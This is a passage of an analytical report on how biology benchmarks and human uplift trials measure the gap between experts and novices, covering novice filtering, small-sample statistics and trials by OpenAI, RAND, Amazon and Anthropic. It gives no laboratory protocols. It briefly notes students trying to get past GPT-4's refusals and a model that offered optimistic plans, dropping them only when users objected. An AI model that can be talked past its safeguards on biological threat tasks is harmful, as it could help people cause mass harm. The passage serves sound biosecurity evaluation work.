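Both developers compared experts with standalone models, so their results don't show whether a person needs training to do well. LAB-Bench had no novice group, and Rodriques mentions no untrained people taking the test or checking the questions. The experts' 79% score on ProtocolQA is good evidence that trained people can usually find the planted error. But the original comparison doesn't rule out that careful readers with no biology training could find it, say, 70% of the time, in which case the questions would mostly measure careful reading.

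The expert–novice gap could easily differ between LAB-Bench categories. An attentive person with no science background might do well on some table questions, since the information is in the table, but would probably struggle with Cloning Scenarios, which require understanding how several steps of an experiment fit together. A single gap for the whole benchmark would average over these differences and be hard to interpret.

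LAB-Bench had no novice group, so the case for it rests mainly on the content of its questions. Rodriques argues that any useful research assistant would have to match people on all eight categories, and that high accuracy on Cloning Scenarios would probably be enough to make a system valuable to molecular biologists. This may well be right, but the argument is based on what the tasks look like. Ho and Berg reason the same way when they judge the virology test much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench, because the virology test's questions target tacit knowledge while LAB-Bench builds on published information.

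Untrained people did attempt the virology test's questions, but SecureBio's announcement gives no score for them. SecureBio also used their answers to decide which questions to keep, so their failure on the 322 remaining questions is not a valid novice baseline.

### Why a novice filter is circular

Suppose a developer has 500 questions that experts and novices both get right 20% of the time, purely by luck. Three novices try every question, and the developer drops any question that at least one of them gets right. The chance that all three miss a given question is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so about 256 questions remain.

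The three testers score 0% on those 256 questions because the developer kept only questions that all three had missed. The experts' answers played no part in the selection, so the experts still score about 20% by guessing. This creates a 20-point gap between experts and novices on a test where the experts know nothing extra. Three new novices would also score about 20% on the same questions, and the gap would disappear.

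A known-groups comparison checks whether experts outscore novices, and it is useful mainly because they might not. But if questions were removed whenever these same novices answered them correctly, the novices score zero on the rest, and a gap appears unless the experts also score zero. The gap is equally certain whether the test measures practical skill, book knowledge or luck, so it is not evidence for any of them.

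#### What the filter is for

SecureBio still had good reason to filter out questions that anyone could answer with a search engine, because such questions are a poor measure of uplift. It also wanted the questions to resemble the problems that researchers take to a senior colleague, which a quick search wouldn't solve.

A second invented example is more realistic and shows the filter doing this. Suppose 150 of the 500 questions have answers that are easy to find online. Novices get 80% of these right and experts get 90%. The other 350 questions require more than a search, and novices get 5% of them right while experts get 25%. The developer again uses three testers and drops every question that any of them answers correctly.

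| Group | Score on all 500 questions | Score on the roughly 301 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 44.5% | 25.3% |
| New novices | 27.5% | 5.3% |
| The three testers | 27.5% | 0% |

Filtering removes almost all the searchable questions, because the chance that all three testers miss one is only 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 300 of the harder questions remain. The drop in novices' scores from 27.5% to 5.3% is real, because new novices would show it too. Only the testers' further drop of 5.3 points, to zero, is circular, because the filter kept only questions they had missed.

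The filter changes the ratio between the groups' scores much more than the gap in points. Experts lead new novices by 17 points before filtering and 20 points after, but the ratio of their scores rises from 1.6 to nearly five. If a developer reported that experts do five times as well as novices, that figure would reflect the choice of questions as much as the difference between the groups.

The real filter was probably closer to the second example than to the first. If SecureBio's non-experts answered in the multi-select format, they would rarely have guessed the right answer, so lucky guesses would have eliminated few questions.

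Even if the gap also appears with new novices, it applies only to the questions that passed the filter. SecureBio chose problems it expected people to fail without experienced guidance, so a novice's low score doesn't show that the same novice would fail at most problems that come up in a virology laboratory. Many of those problems have answers online, and the filter removed questions like that.

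The boundary also changes over time. Ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell participants in their no-AI group to avoid those answers. A developer who ran the same filter today without that instruction would probably discard more questions.

#### Wrong answer keys

Novice filters also tend to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Such a question will nearly always pass the filter, because even testers who reason correctly will be marked wrong. Suppose 25 of the 350 harder questions in the second example have wrong keys. They make up 5% of the original 500 questions but about 8% of those left after filtering.

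Peer review should catch many mistakes in the answer key, which is why SecureBio's virologists checked the questions. Where models consistently disagreed with the key, some of the keyed answers could still be wrong, though the models could equally be wrong. Any remaining errors would also lower the expert baseline, because experts who answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong.

#### Using new people

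A developer can avoid this circularity by recruiting six novices, using three to filter the questions and the other three to measure the novice score on the questions that remain. In the first example, the second group would score about 20%, showing the developer that the gap was not real. Three people give a rough estimate, but together they answer hundreds of questions, which is enough to distinguish 20% from zero.

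SecureBio took a similar precaution with experts by not testing them on questions they had written or reviewed. If reviewers help decide which questions stay in a test, their scores on the remaining questions will be inflated. There was no equivalent precaution for novices until Zhang and colleagues gave 60 of the virology questions and 28 from LAB-Bench to people who had not helped build either test. Those with only the internet averaged 5.1% on the virology questions. If the original testers had missed every remaining question, using their scores as the novice baseline would therefore have overstated the gap by about five points.

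## How do untrained people score on the same questions?

Zhang and colleagues published their uplift study in February 2026. Most of them were at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models. The scores of participants who worked without AI can serve as a novice baseline for several tests.

### Who took part

Zhang and colleagues counted people as novices if they reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, though two had studied computing. They answered the written questions over two months for $28 an hour. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They earned $50 an hour, and most did a single long coding or design task.

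| Task set | Task | Questions | Time limit for each | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours | Non-science |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory methods for human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours | Non-science |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours | Non-science |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research tasks | 28 | 1.5 hours | Non-science |
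| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours | Non-science |
| World Class Biology | Research problems with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours | Non-science |
| ABC-Bench | Biology tasks that require coding | 3 | 5 hours | Science |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours | Science |

The ten non-science participants alternated between answering questions with only the internet and answering them with the internet and several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the coding and design tasks, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of these two conditions. Everyone wrote down a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes, and stopped when time ran out or they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

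Because the same people alternated between working with and without a model, differences in ability between them largely cancel out. However, someone could learn a fact from a model one day and use it on an unaided question the next, which would raise the novice baseline a little.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues had expert baselines for four of the eight sets. The table gives percentage scores for the three multi-select sets and LAB-Bench.

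| Task set | Unaided novices | Experts | Aided novices | Expert–novice gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 17.1 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 31.0 | 41.3 | 20.6 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | below 25.3 | 32.5 | 25.3 | more than 7.2 points |
| LAB-Bench | below 42.2 | not stated | 42.2 | unknown |

For the last two rows, the paper shows the unaided scores only in charts. Its text says that aided novices did better than unaided novices on every set except Long-Form Virology, so the aided scores are upper limits for the unaided ones. Unaided novices therefore scored below 25.3% on the molecular biology questions, which makes the expert–novice gap there more than 7 points. On LAB-Bench they scored below 42.2%, and part of that score could come from guessing.

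The experts' 22.2% on the virology questions nearly matches the 22.1% that SecureBio had published for the full test, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused that baseline. If so, the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions behind the expert score. This matters little if the 60 were chosen at random. If an expert's chance of success varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for 60 random questions would typically differ from the average for all 322 by about 3 points, much less than the 17-point gap.

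### How many answers are behind the 5.1%?

A score of 5.1% depends on a few right answers. Zhang and colleagues list two participants for each of the 60 virology questions but don't say whether that is two in total or two per condition. If it is two in total, about 59 attempts were unaided, and a score of 5.1% means three right answers. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly 2% to 14%.

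The other scores suggest that there were twice as many answers. Aided novices scored 27.7% on the virology questions, which matches 33 right out of 119 but no whole number right out of 58 to 62. They scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, which matches 5 out of 18. The study lists 18 questions with one participant each, so it must count participants separately for each condition. If the scores are simple proportions, the 5.1% is probably six right answers out of 117 or 118, with an interval of roughly 2% to 11%.

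Even that interval is a little too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent. They came from at most ten people, who gave about a dozen each, and one unusually capable person could have supplied several of the six right answers. If answers from the same person had a modest correlation of 0.05, the interval would widen to about 2% to 12%, still well below the experts' 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices' score of 10.4% is consistent with 8 right answers out of 77, which gives an interval of about 5% to 19%. Experts scored 31.0%.

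Luck is therefore a poor explanation for either gap. It is less certain that another ten untrained people would score about the same, because the sample was only ten employees and students, mostly with arts and social science backgrounds.

### How far guessing can go

The guessing floor is the score a person would get by flipping a coin for each statement. For a multi-select question with k statements, it is 1 ÷ 2^k. The table compares this floor with the scores of people who judge 60% or 80% of statements correctly, assuming independent errors.

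| Statements in the question | Coin flipping | 60% of statements correct | 80% of statements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 13.0% | 41.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.7% |

The novices' 5.1% on the virology test, or six right answers out of 118, is not far above what guessing would produce. If the questions had four to ten statements each, with every number equally common, flipping a coin for each statement would average about 1.8%, or two right answers. It would produce six or more only about 2% of the time, so the novices would probably have known or found out something relevant.

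But people can guess better than by flipping a coin for each statement. If a question has six statements and two are true, someone who picks two at random will be right one time in 15, or 6.7%. A group that guessed this well could match the novices' score without knowing any virology.

The number of statements per question also affects how large the expert–novice gap looks. In the table, the person who judges 80% of statements correctly outscores the person who judges 60% correctly by 28 points on four-statement questions but by only 10 points on ten-statement questions, while the ratio of their scores rises from about 3 to about 18. Each person's knowledge is the same in both cases, so an evaluator comparing gaps on two multi-select tests needs to know how many statements each test uses.

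Experts got full marks on the virology questions more than four times as often as the unaided novices, but by a rough estimate they judged only about 1.3 times as many individual statements correctly. If every question had six statements, the full-mark rates imply that experts judged about 78% of statements correctly and novices about 61%.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a measure that gives partial credit, called edit distance, which counts how many choices a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Aided novices did better on it than unaided novices at every checkpoint. Edit distances for experts would better show how much more they know than novices, because the measure distinguishes someone who made one mistake from someone who got everything wrong.

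### Virology training or scientific literacy?

The non-science participants differed from the virologists in much more than their knowledge of virology. After working on a human pathogen question with only the internet, one wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". Another described sifting through virology papers with no background knowledge and compared it to solving a logic puzzle.

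A chemist or a plant biologist would have found those papers much easier to read, even with no virology training, so some of the 17-point gap on the virology test probably comes from general scientific education. The study offers no way to estimate how much, because nobody with a science degree but no virology training answered the virology questions. The 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds did only the coding and design tasks.

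SecureBio's undated notes for question writers, apparently for the virology test, define a difficult question as one that even a trained biologist from another field could not easily answer after a fairly serious search of the literature. Biologists from other fields would therefore be the best people to test whether the questions meet that definition. If they scored close to 5%, the gap would mostly reflect specialised knowledge. If they scored close to 22%, it would mostly reflect scientific literacy, and the questions would be easier for outsiders than SecureBio intended.

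The novice group also included people with some scientific experience. One person who answered a LAB-Bench question without AI mentioned using past wet-lab work, and another was studying for a master's in psychology with a focus on neuroscience. Their answers may have made the gap slightly smaller than it would be for people with no scientific experience.

#### Time and effort

Novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, and experts had 15 to 30. The extra time seems to have made little difference to the novices' scores. Zhang and colleagues found that unaided scores stayed largely flat from one checkpoint to the next. Experts might have gained more from an extra hour, since they would know what to look up. If so, the gap would have been wider with equal time limits.

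Pay may have had the opposite effect. Most of the people answering written questions were staff who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this left them little reason to cheat by using AI. But they also had little incentive to keep working on a question they did not understand, especially when they could stop after half an hour without progress. Low effort would have lowered the novice baseline and made the gap look larger. A small bonus for each right answer would have helped rule this out, but it would also have made cheating more tempting.

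### A comparison between people who can all program

The coding tasks allow a comparison between groups that are more alike. On one *ABC-Bench* task, designing pieces of DNA on a computer, unaided novices scored 16.7% and aided novices scored 77.8%. In June 2026, *ABC-Bench* reported an expert baseline of 33% for that task, from 12 biologists with the same five-hour limit. The experts therefore scored about 16 points higher than the unaided novices, and everyone in both groups knew Python.

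Too few people took part for the gap to mean much. Zhang and colleagues list 15 participants for each ABC-Bench task. If they marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, the scores would fit one success among six unaided novices and seven among nine aided ones. One more success in the unaided group would then have raised its score to 33%, the same as the experts'. The expert score also has a stated uncertainty of 12 points either way, and the two papers may have marked the task differently.

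Programming ability could still affect the result. The experts made mistakes in programming logic as well as in biology, and some of the novices with engineering backgrounds may have been better programmers than the biologists. That would narrow the gap between novices and experts even if the biologists understood the biology much better. The scores are better evidence that the AI models helped (16.7% versus 77.8%) than that biology training did (16.7% versus 33%).

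### When aided novices outscore experts

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline. They name the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test among the three, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test as the exception. The differences are less certain than this summary suggests.

If aided novices got 33 of 119 virology answers right, the 95% interval for their 27.7% score is about 20% to 36%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. On the human pathogen questions, 33 right out of 80 gives an interval of about 31% to 52%, which barely excludes the experts' 31.0%. The experts' lead on the molecular biology questions could also be due to chance. These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the expert scores or for each novice answering many questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.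 It is safer to conclude that novices with AI scored about as well as experts on all three sets. The rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology questions, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

The aided novices also had more time than the experts, and their scores on the human pathogen questions rose as they kept working. Their best guesses at the 30-minute mark would be a fairer comparison with experts who had at most 30 minutes.

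#### Is the test measuring information that a model can supply?

Matching an expert's score is still remarkable for someone with a film degree. Nobody acquires a virologist's practical skill in 90 minutes, so the score must depend largely on what a model can convey in writing. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the virology test's text-only questions, so anyone who copied its answers would also have beaten the experts.

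Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% of the novices who had AI help asked a model for a direct answer at least once, for instance by pasting in the question. They also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. One participant who used AI on a human pathogen question wrote that it felt more like finding answers than learning the underlying principles. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but checking is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

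The alternating design also suggests that the models taught participants little virology. The same people scored 27.7% on virology questions with the models and 5.1% without them. If they had learned much from the models, they should have scored higher on the questions they answered alone. Scale AI introduces the study by suggesting that a model can sometimes let people approximate years of biology study in hours. That may describe the scores fairly, but participants apparently lost most of the benefit when they worked without the model.

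The Long-Form Virology results also suggest that access to the right information greatly affects scores. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main research paper needed for the exercise. Participants without AI scored 58.2%, slightly more than the 53.4% scored by those with it. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information. These participants had science or engineering backgrounds, though, so the English and film graduates might have found the paper much less useful.

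This makes it harder to interpret the expert–novice gap as a measure of tacit knowledge. If a chatbot can state the answer, a person does not have to learn it through laboratory work, even if the knowledge is obscure and scattered. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study, similarly classes these tasks as knowledge retrieval, reasoning and protocol design, and treats physical laboratory work as a separate barrier.

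#### Or is it detecting the risk it was built for?

SecureBio could reasonably reply that the test works as intended. Its notes for question writers describe the test as a way to compare experts, non-experts and AI models on practical laboratory questions, and to assess how well models help people with difficult specialised tasks. If an untrained person can use a chatbot to give a virologist's answers, the chatbot is supplying help that once had to come from a virologist. The person's understanding matters less if they only need to follow the answer.

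Satellite navigation is a useful comparison. A visitor with a navigation app may find an address as quickly as a local taxi driver, without knowing the streets or learning anything about the city. The app makes a difference, but the visitor still has to be able to drive.

The two interpretations are compatible. The results suggest that a high score on the virology test is now weak evidence of a person's own skill if that person had access to a model, and that models can give outsiders a kind of help that used to be hard to get. People disagree about how useful that help is, which depends on whether novices in a real laboratory fail mainly because they lack good advice or because they can't carry it out.

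The question format probably makes a model's help look more useful than it would be in practice. Hong and colleagues (2026), who ran the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write these questions in technical language, yet people often use the scores to predict how useful a model will be to novices. Each virology question describes the failed experiment accurately and lists the possible answers. A novice working alone would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, then work out which details to tell the model.

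Novices are also poor at judging when an answer is right. Across the study, when aided participants said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for unaided participants. In a laboratory, people this overconfident would often act on wrong answers. Failed experiments might help them correct some of these mistakes over repeated attempts, but a written test gives no such feedback.

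#### The missing group

An evaluator would also need to test experts with AI to find out whether training still matters once everyone has a model. Zhang and colleagues tested unaided novices, aided novices and unaided experts, but no aided experts. If aided virologists scored 28% on the virology questions, about the same as the aided novices, the model would have replaced almost everything that training contributes to the score. If they scored 45%, training would still add about 17 points, perhaps because virologists ask better questions or recognise wrong answers.

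## What have trials with PhD-level scientists and students shown?

OpenAI's January 2024 trial included experts who could use an AI model, a group that Zhang and colleagues left out. It split 50 biologists and 50 students into four groups of 25, with half of the biologists and half of the students using GPT-4. This design could have measured both the expert–novice gap and the uplift for each kind of participant, but the trial settled neither, mostly because of who the students were and which version of GPT-4 they used.

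### How OpenAI ran the trial

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage OpenAI identifies in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours and spent 20 to 30 minutes on a typical task. Those without GPT-4 could use websites, databases and their existing knowledge. OpenAI told them that using any AI chatbot or AI search tool would disqualify them.

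A specialist with a PhD in virology marked the answers against a rubric, and a second specialist checked the marks. The accuracy mark depended on whether an answer contained all the key steps. A separate completeness mark covered the tacit details needed to carry out those steps.

| | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Standard | Research-only, did not refuse |
| Uplift in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.25 | 0.88 |
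| Uplift in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Conversations with a refusal | about 10% | about 1% |
| Median time to finish | 3.16 hours | 3.03 hours |
| Daily use of language models outside the trial | about half | very few |

None of these uplifts was statistically significant by the test OpenAI chose. GPT-4 didn't make the scientists or the students faster, and answers from all four groups also scored low on innovation.

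### How far apart were experts and students without AI?

OpenAI gives the uplift for each group in its text but puts the internet-only scores in charts. It also reports that GPT-4 brought students up to the expert baseline on two tasks, magnification and formulation, which is enough to estimate how large the expert–novice gap on those tasks could have been.

On any task where students with GPT-4 scored at least as high as experts without it, the gap between experts and students without GPT-4 can't be larger than the students' uplift. That uplift averaged 0.25 points over five tasks, or 1.25 points in total. OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised scores on almost every task. If it lowered none of the students' scores, their total uplift on magnification and formulation was at most 1.25 points, so the gap on those two tasks averaged no more than about 0.6 points out of 10. Even if students did a full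 point worse with GPT-4 on one of the other tasks, the average gap would be at most about 1.1 points.

That lead is small for people with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and the estimate is imprecise. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a measured gap of 0.6 between two groups of 25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 2.0. The gap may have been larger on the other three tasks, where OpenAI mentions no similar catching up.

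One likely reason for the small gap is that the students were older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI had required at least one university-level biology course and set no upper limit. Because of the group's makeup, it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare the students with the experts.

The tasks may also have rewarded search skill more than scientific training. OpenAI was surprised by how much relevant information was already online and easy to find. A student who finds a good paper in 20 minutes can copy its steps as well as a biologist can, so both will get similar marks on a rubric that checks for those steps.

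The marking probably added noise. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy marks for later ones, because in a laboratory that mistake would spoil everything after it. This rule is sensible for judging whether a plan would work, but it means that a biologist who leaves out one early step and explains the rest perfectly can score as low as someone who understands almost nothing.

### Why the two uplift figures can't be compared

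Experts may well get more out of a model than students do, but the difference between 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students can't show it, because only the experts had the research-only GPT-4. OpenAI had trained that version to answer hazardous biology questions directly. For security reasons, it offered the model only to the vetted experts, who worked at a monitored site without their phones.

The two uplifts differ by 0.63 points. Part of this difference may come from expertise and part from the version of the model, but the two effects can't be separated using this trial's data. Separating them would require a group of students using the research-only version or a group of experts using the standard one.

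Several details suggest that the model version mattered. Students with the standard model spent a good deal of time trying to get past its refusals. The research-only model also wrote longer answers, which would help with a completeness mark. In one example, it listed 18 items and the standard model listed 10. OpenAI suspected that aided answers scored higher on completeness partly because models write down more, while people searching the web don't record every detail they find. However, a GPT-4 check for refusals and technical errors found problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. That is a much smaller difference than the 10% and 1% in the table, which came from a simple search for typical refusal wording.

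Some evidence also suggests that expertise has an effect. OpenAI read a sample of ten answers from each group, along with the accompanying conversations, and found that the experts had asked more detailed questions. The students had far more practice with chatbots, but OpenAI found no relation between earlier use and accuracy.

Chance could also explain the whole difference. OpenAI notes that if it had tested only total accuracy, the uplift would have been significant, presumably for the experts. This implies that the experts' uplift of 0.88 points had a standard error of about 0.5 points or less. If the standard error was 0.45 for each group, the standard error of the difference between the two uplifts would be 0.45 × √2, or 0.64, which is as large as the difference.

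OpenAI's next trial, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), had a better design. The company again recruited experts and novices, but randomly assigned them to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version. Including both versions makes it possible to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of participants' training. The card plots the pass rates but doesn't discuss how the experts compared with the novices.

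### The dispute over significance

OpenAI tested each task and each mark separately, for students and experts, and then applied a Bonferroni correction. This divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, because running more tests makes chance findings more likely. With ten tests of accuracy (five tasks and two groups), the threshold would fall to 0.5%. A trial comparing 25 people with 25 others would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about one standard deviation on a given task, compared with about 0.7 without the correction.

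Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the wrong test. The correction is appropriate when researchers try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one works. From the start, OpenAI's one question was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test of total accuracy would have answered it. Marcus seems right, and OpenAI's footnote supports his point. OpenAI also acknowledged that missing a real effect may be much worse here than a false alarm.

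Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. When OpenAI counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance, but the results weren't independent like coin tosses, because the same 25 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few better researchers, they would raise its results on every task.

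Marcus also highlighted the formulation task, where one of 25 experts reached 8 out of 10 with the internet alone and four of 25 did with GPT-4. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that score anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. The internet-only result also shows how demanding the rubric was. Matching the expert baseline on formulation meant matching a group in which 96% of people fell short of the score that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern.

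### RAND's trial and a student-only trial by Amazon

Earlier in January 2024, the research institute RAND had published a similar trial by Mouton and colleagues. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), its 45 participants had varying experience with biology and language models. RAND randomly assigned their 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial used models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the teams' plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Matthew Walsh (2024) thought this conclusion might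 overstate a result about written plans. With only 15 teams, the trial might also have missed a fairly large effect.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a trial of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. They avoided OpenAI's problem with overqualified students by setting both a minimum and a maximum level of education. For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a major or minor in biology or a related field. One group planned without a model, another planned with one, and a third planned without a model on one day and revised its plans with a model the next. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

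Graders rated some plans written with the model's help as equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological tasks. "Expert instruction" here means what the graders thought a teacher with a PhD would provide. No experts did the tasks, so nobody knows how many PhD biologists would have reached that rating in the same time.

The revision group's results are also harder to interpret than the other groups' results. People usually improve a plan when they get a second day to work on it, and no group revised its plans without a model, so some of any improvement could come from the extra time rather than the model.

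### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published results from human trials alongside its models since 2024, and uses them to help judge whether a model has reached the company's risk thresholds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that Anthropic's first report, of "minor uplift" for Claude 3, did not give the number of participants or full details of the method. For the 2025 trials, Gupta and colleagues list uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Ratios like these are hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

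#### Counting critical failures

By 2026 Anthropic was also counting the critical failures in participants' written work. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from a virology trial in which nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

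A count of critical failures is easier to interpret than a score out of 10, because a single critical failure may be enough to make a plan fail. Someone who cuts the number from 6.6 to 4.3 has improved but may be no closer to success. Comparisons between models based on these averages can also be uncertain. People using Opus 4.6 had one more critical failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but if the groups were small, luck or differences between the participants could easily produce a gap of that size.

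#### Specialists and generalists with Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an exercise in which Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired each of five PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, using a version of the model without its usual safeguards. This defensive task calls for planning skills similar to those a harmful project would need. The exercise compared two teams that included a plant disease specialist with three that included a general microbiologist.

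The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans the specialists had written. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that generalists with a model largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge on this task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

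The exercise is too small to support much of this. If training in plant disease made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams from five. Even that result would have been weak evidence of a gap, and failing to find a gap is little evidence that none exists. With four teams of each kind, the specialists would take the top four places by chance only one time in 70.

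Anthropic also does not report any teams that worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the model closed a gap or the gap was already small. The table gives two invented sets of scores out of 100.

| | Specialists alone | Generalists alone | Specialists with model | Generalists with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model closes a large gap | 60 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| The gap was always small | 60 | 57 | 70 | 66 |

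The exercise measured only the last two columns, which are identical in both cases. In the first case, generalists gain 36 points from the model and specialists gain 10. In the second, generalists gain 9 and specialists gain 10, so the model does nothing to replace specialist training.

Anthropic reports that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That is relevant, but people often misjudge what they could have done without help, especially just after working with it for 16 hours. Having two or three teams try the task without the model would have been more convincing.

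#### The newest exercises

Anthropic used similar exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One exercise concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 in the rare-earth exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

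A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score. This is consistent with expertise still helping, but one top score is weak evidence. If half the teams had been experts and expertise made no difference, the top-scoring team would have been an expert team half the time.

Graders also estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. This is closer to the right comparison because it considers what people could do without the model. But the graders were guessing from finished reports, and a longer or more elaborate report could raise their estimates without being more useful. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

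### What can a trial say when no novice took part?

A trial in which everyone has a PhD can't show that a task requires one, because there are no participants without a PhD for comparison. LAB-Bench's original comparison had the same limitation. If all the biologists used a model, as in Anthropic's crop exercise, the trial also doesn't show how well experts perform without a model.

Poor results from PhD-level participants are more informative. If trained biologists with a strong model can't produce a workable plan, untrained people with the same model probably can't either. Reports that all score 3 out of 10 or lower for feasibility therefore offer some reassurance about novices too, provided the graders judged feasibility correctly and the participants tried hard. This reassurance applies only to the model in the trial, so a developer would have to repeat the trial for each stronger model.

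Good results don't transfer to novices in the same way, because the biologists may have supplied some of the skill. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to give optimistic plans and readily corrected them when someone objected, so users who knew what to challenge caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's STEM fellows found that they needed their scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. These are impressions, with no count of the mistakes each kind of user caught, but they suggest that a novice would get less from the same model.

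Experts' ratings of a model may also be a poor guide to how much it would help a student. Anthropic asked biology experts to score the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Experts base that rating partly on how the model's answers compare with what they already know. The same answers might be worth far more to a student who lacks that knowledge, or far less to one who can't use them. Experts also disagreed widely, with two of the chemistry reviewers rating the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it a 0.

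General scientific literacy is unlikely to explain a gap between two kinds of PhD scientist, whereas it could explain one between virologists and film graduates. An unaided version of Anthropic's crop exercise, with more teams, would therefore be a better test of whether the task needs specialist knowledge than most expert–novice comparisons. To learn whether the task needs any scientific training at all, the developer would also have to give it to people who have none.

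## How much depends on who the experts are and how they are tested?

Developers of biology tests define "expert" differently. For the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio required only a year of graduate-level research, although its virologists averaged nearly six years. LAB-Bench's human scores came from PhD-level scientists. Ivanov, who built a troubleshooting test called BioLP-bench, used graduate students because of a limited budget.

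Seniority is only a rough guide to laboratory skill. In SecureBio's account of the virology test, a virologist recalls asking colleagues for help with failed experiments. Those colleagues had from two to twenty years' experience with a technique, and some were still PhD candidates. A student who uses a method every week may well know more about how it fails than a professor who last used it ten years ago. But a minimum of one year's experience lets in people who have learned only a few methods.

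The mix of junior and senior experts can greatly change the expert–novice gap. Suppose junior researchers score 14% on a virology test, senior researchers 28% and unaided novices 5%. The gap is 9 points if the evaluator recruits only juniors, 23 points with only seniors, and 16 points with equal numbers of each. Recruiting only seniors gives the largest gap but also the most spectrum bias, because it leaves out people with intermediate skill.

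### Troubleshooting scores from 36% to 79%

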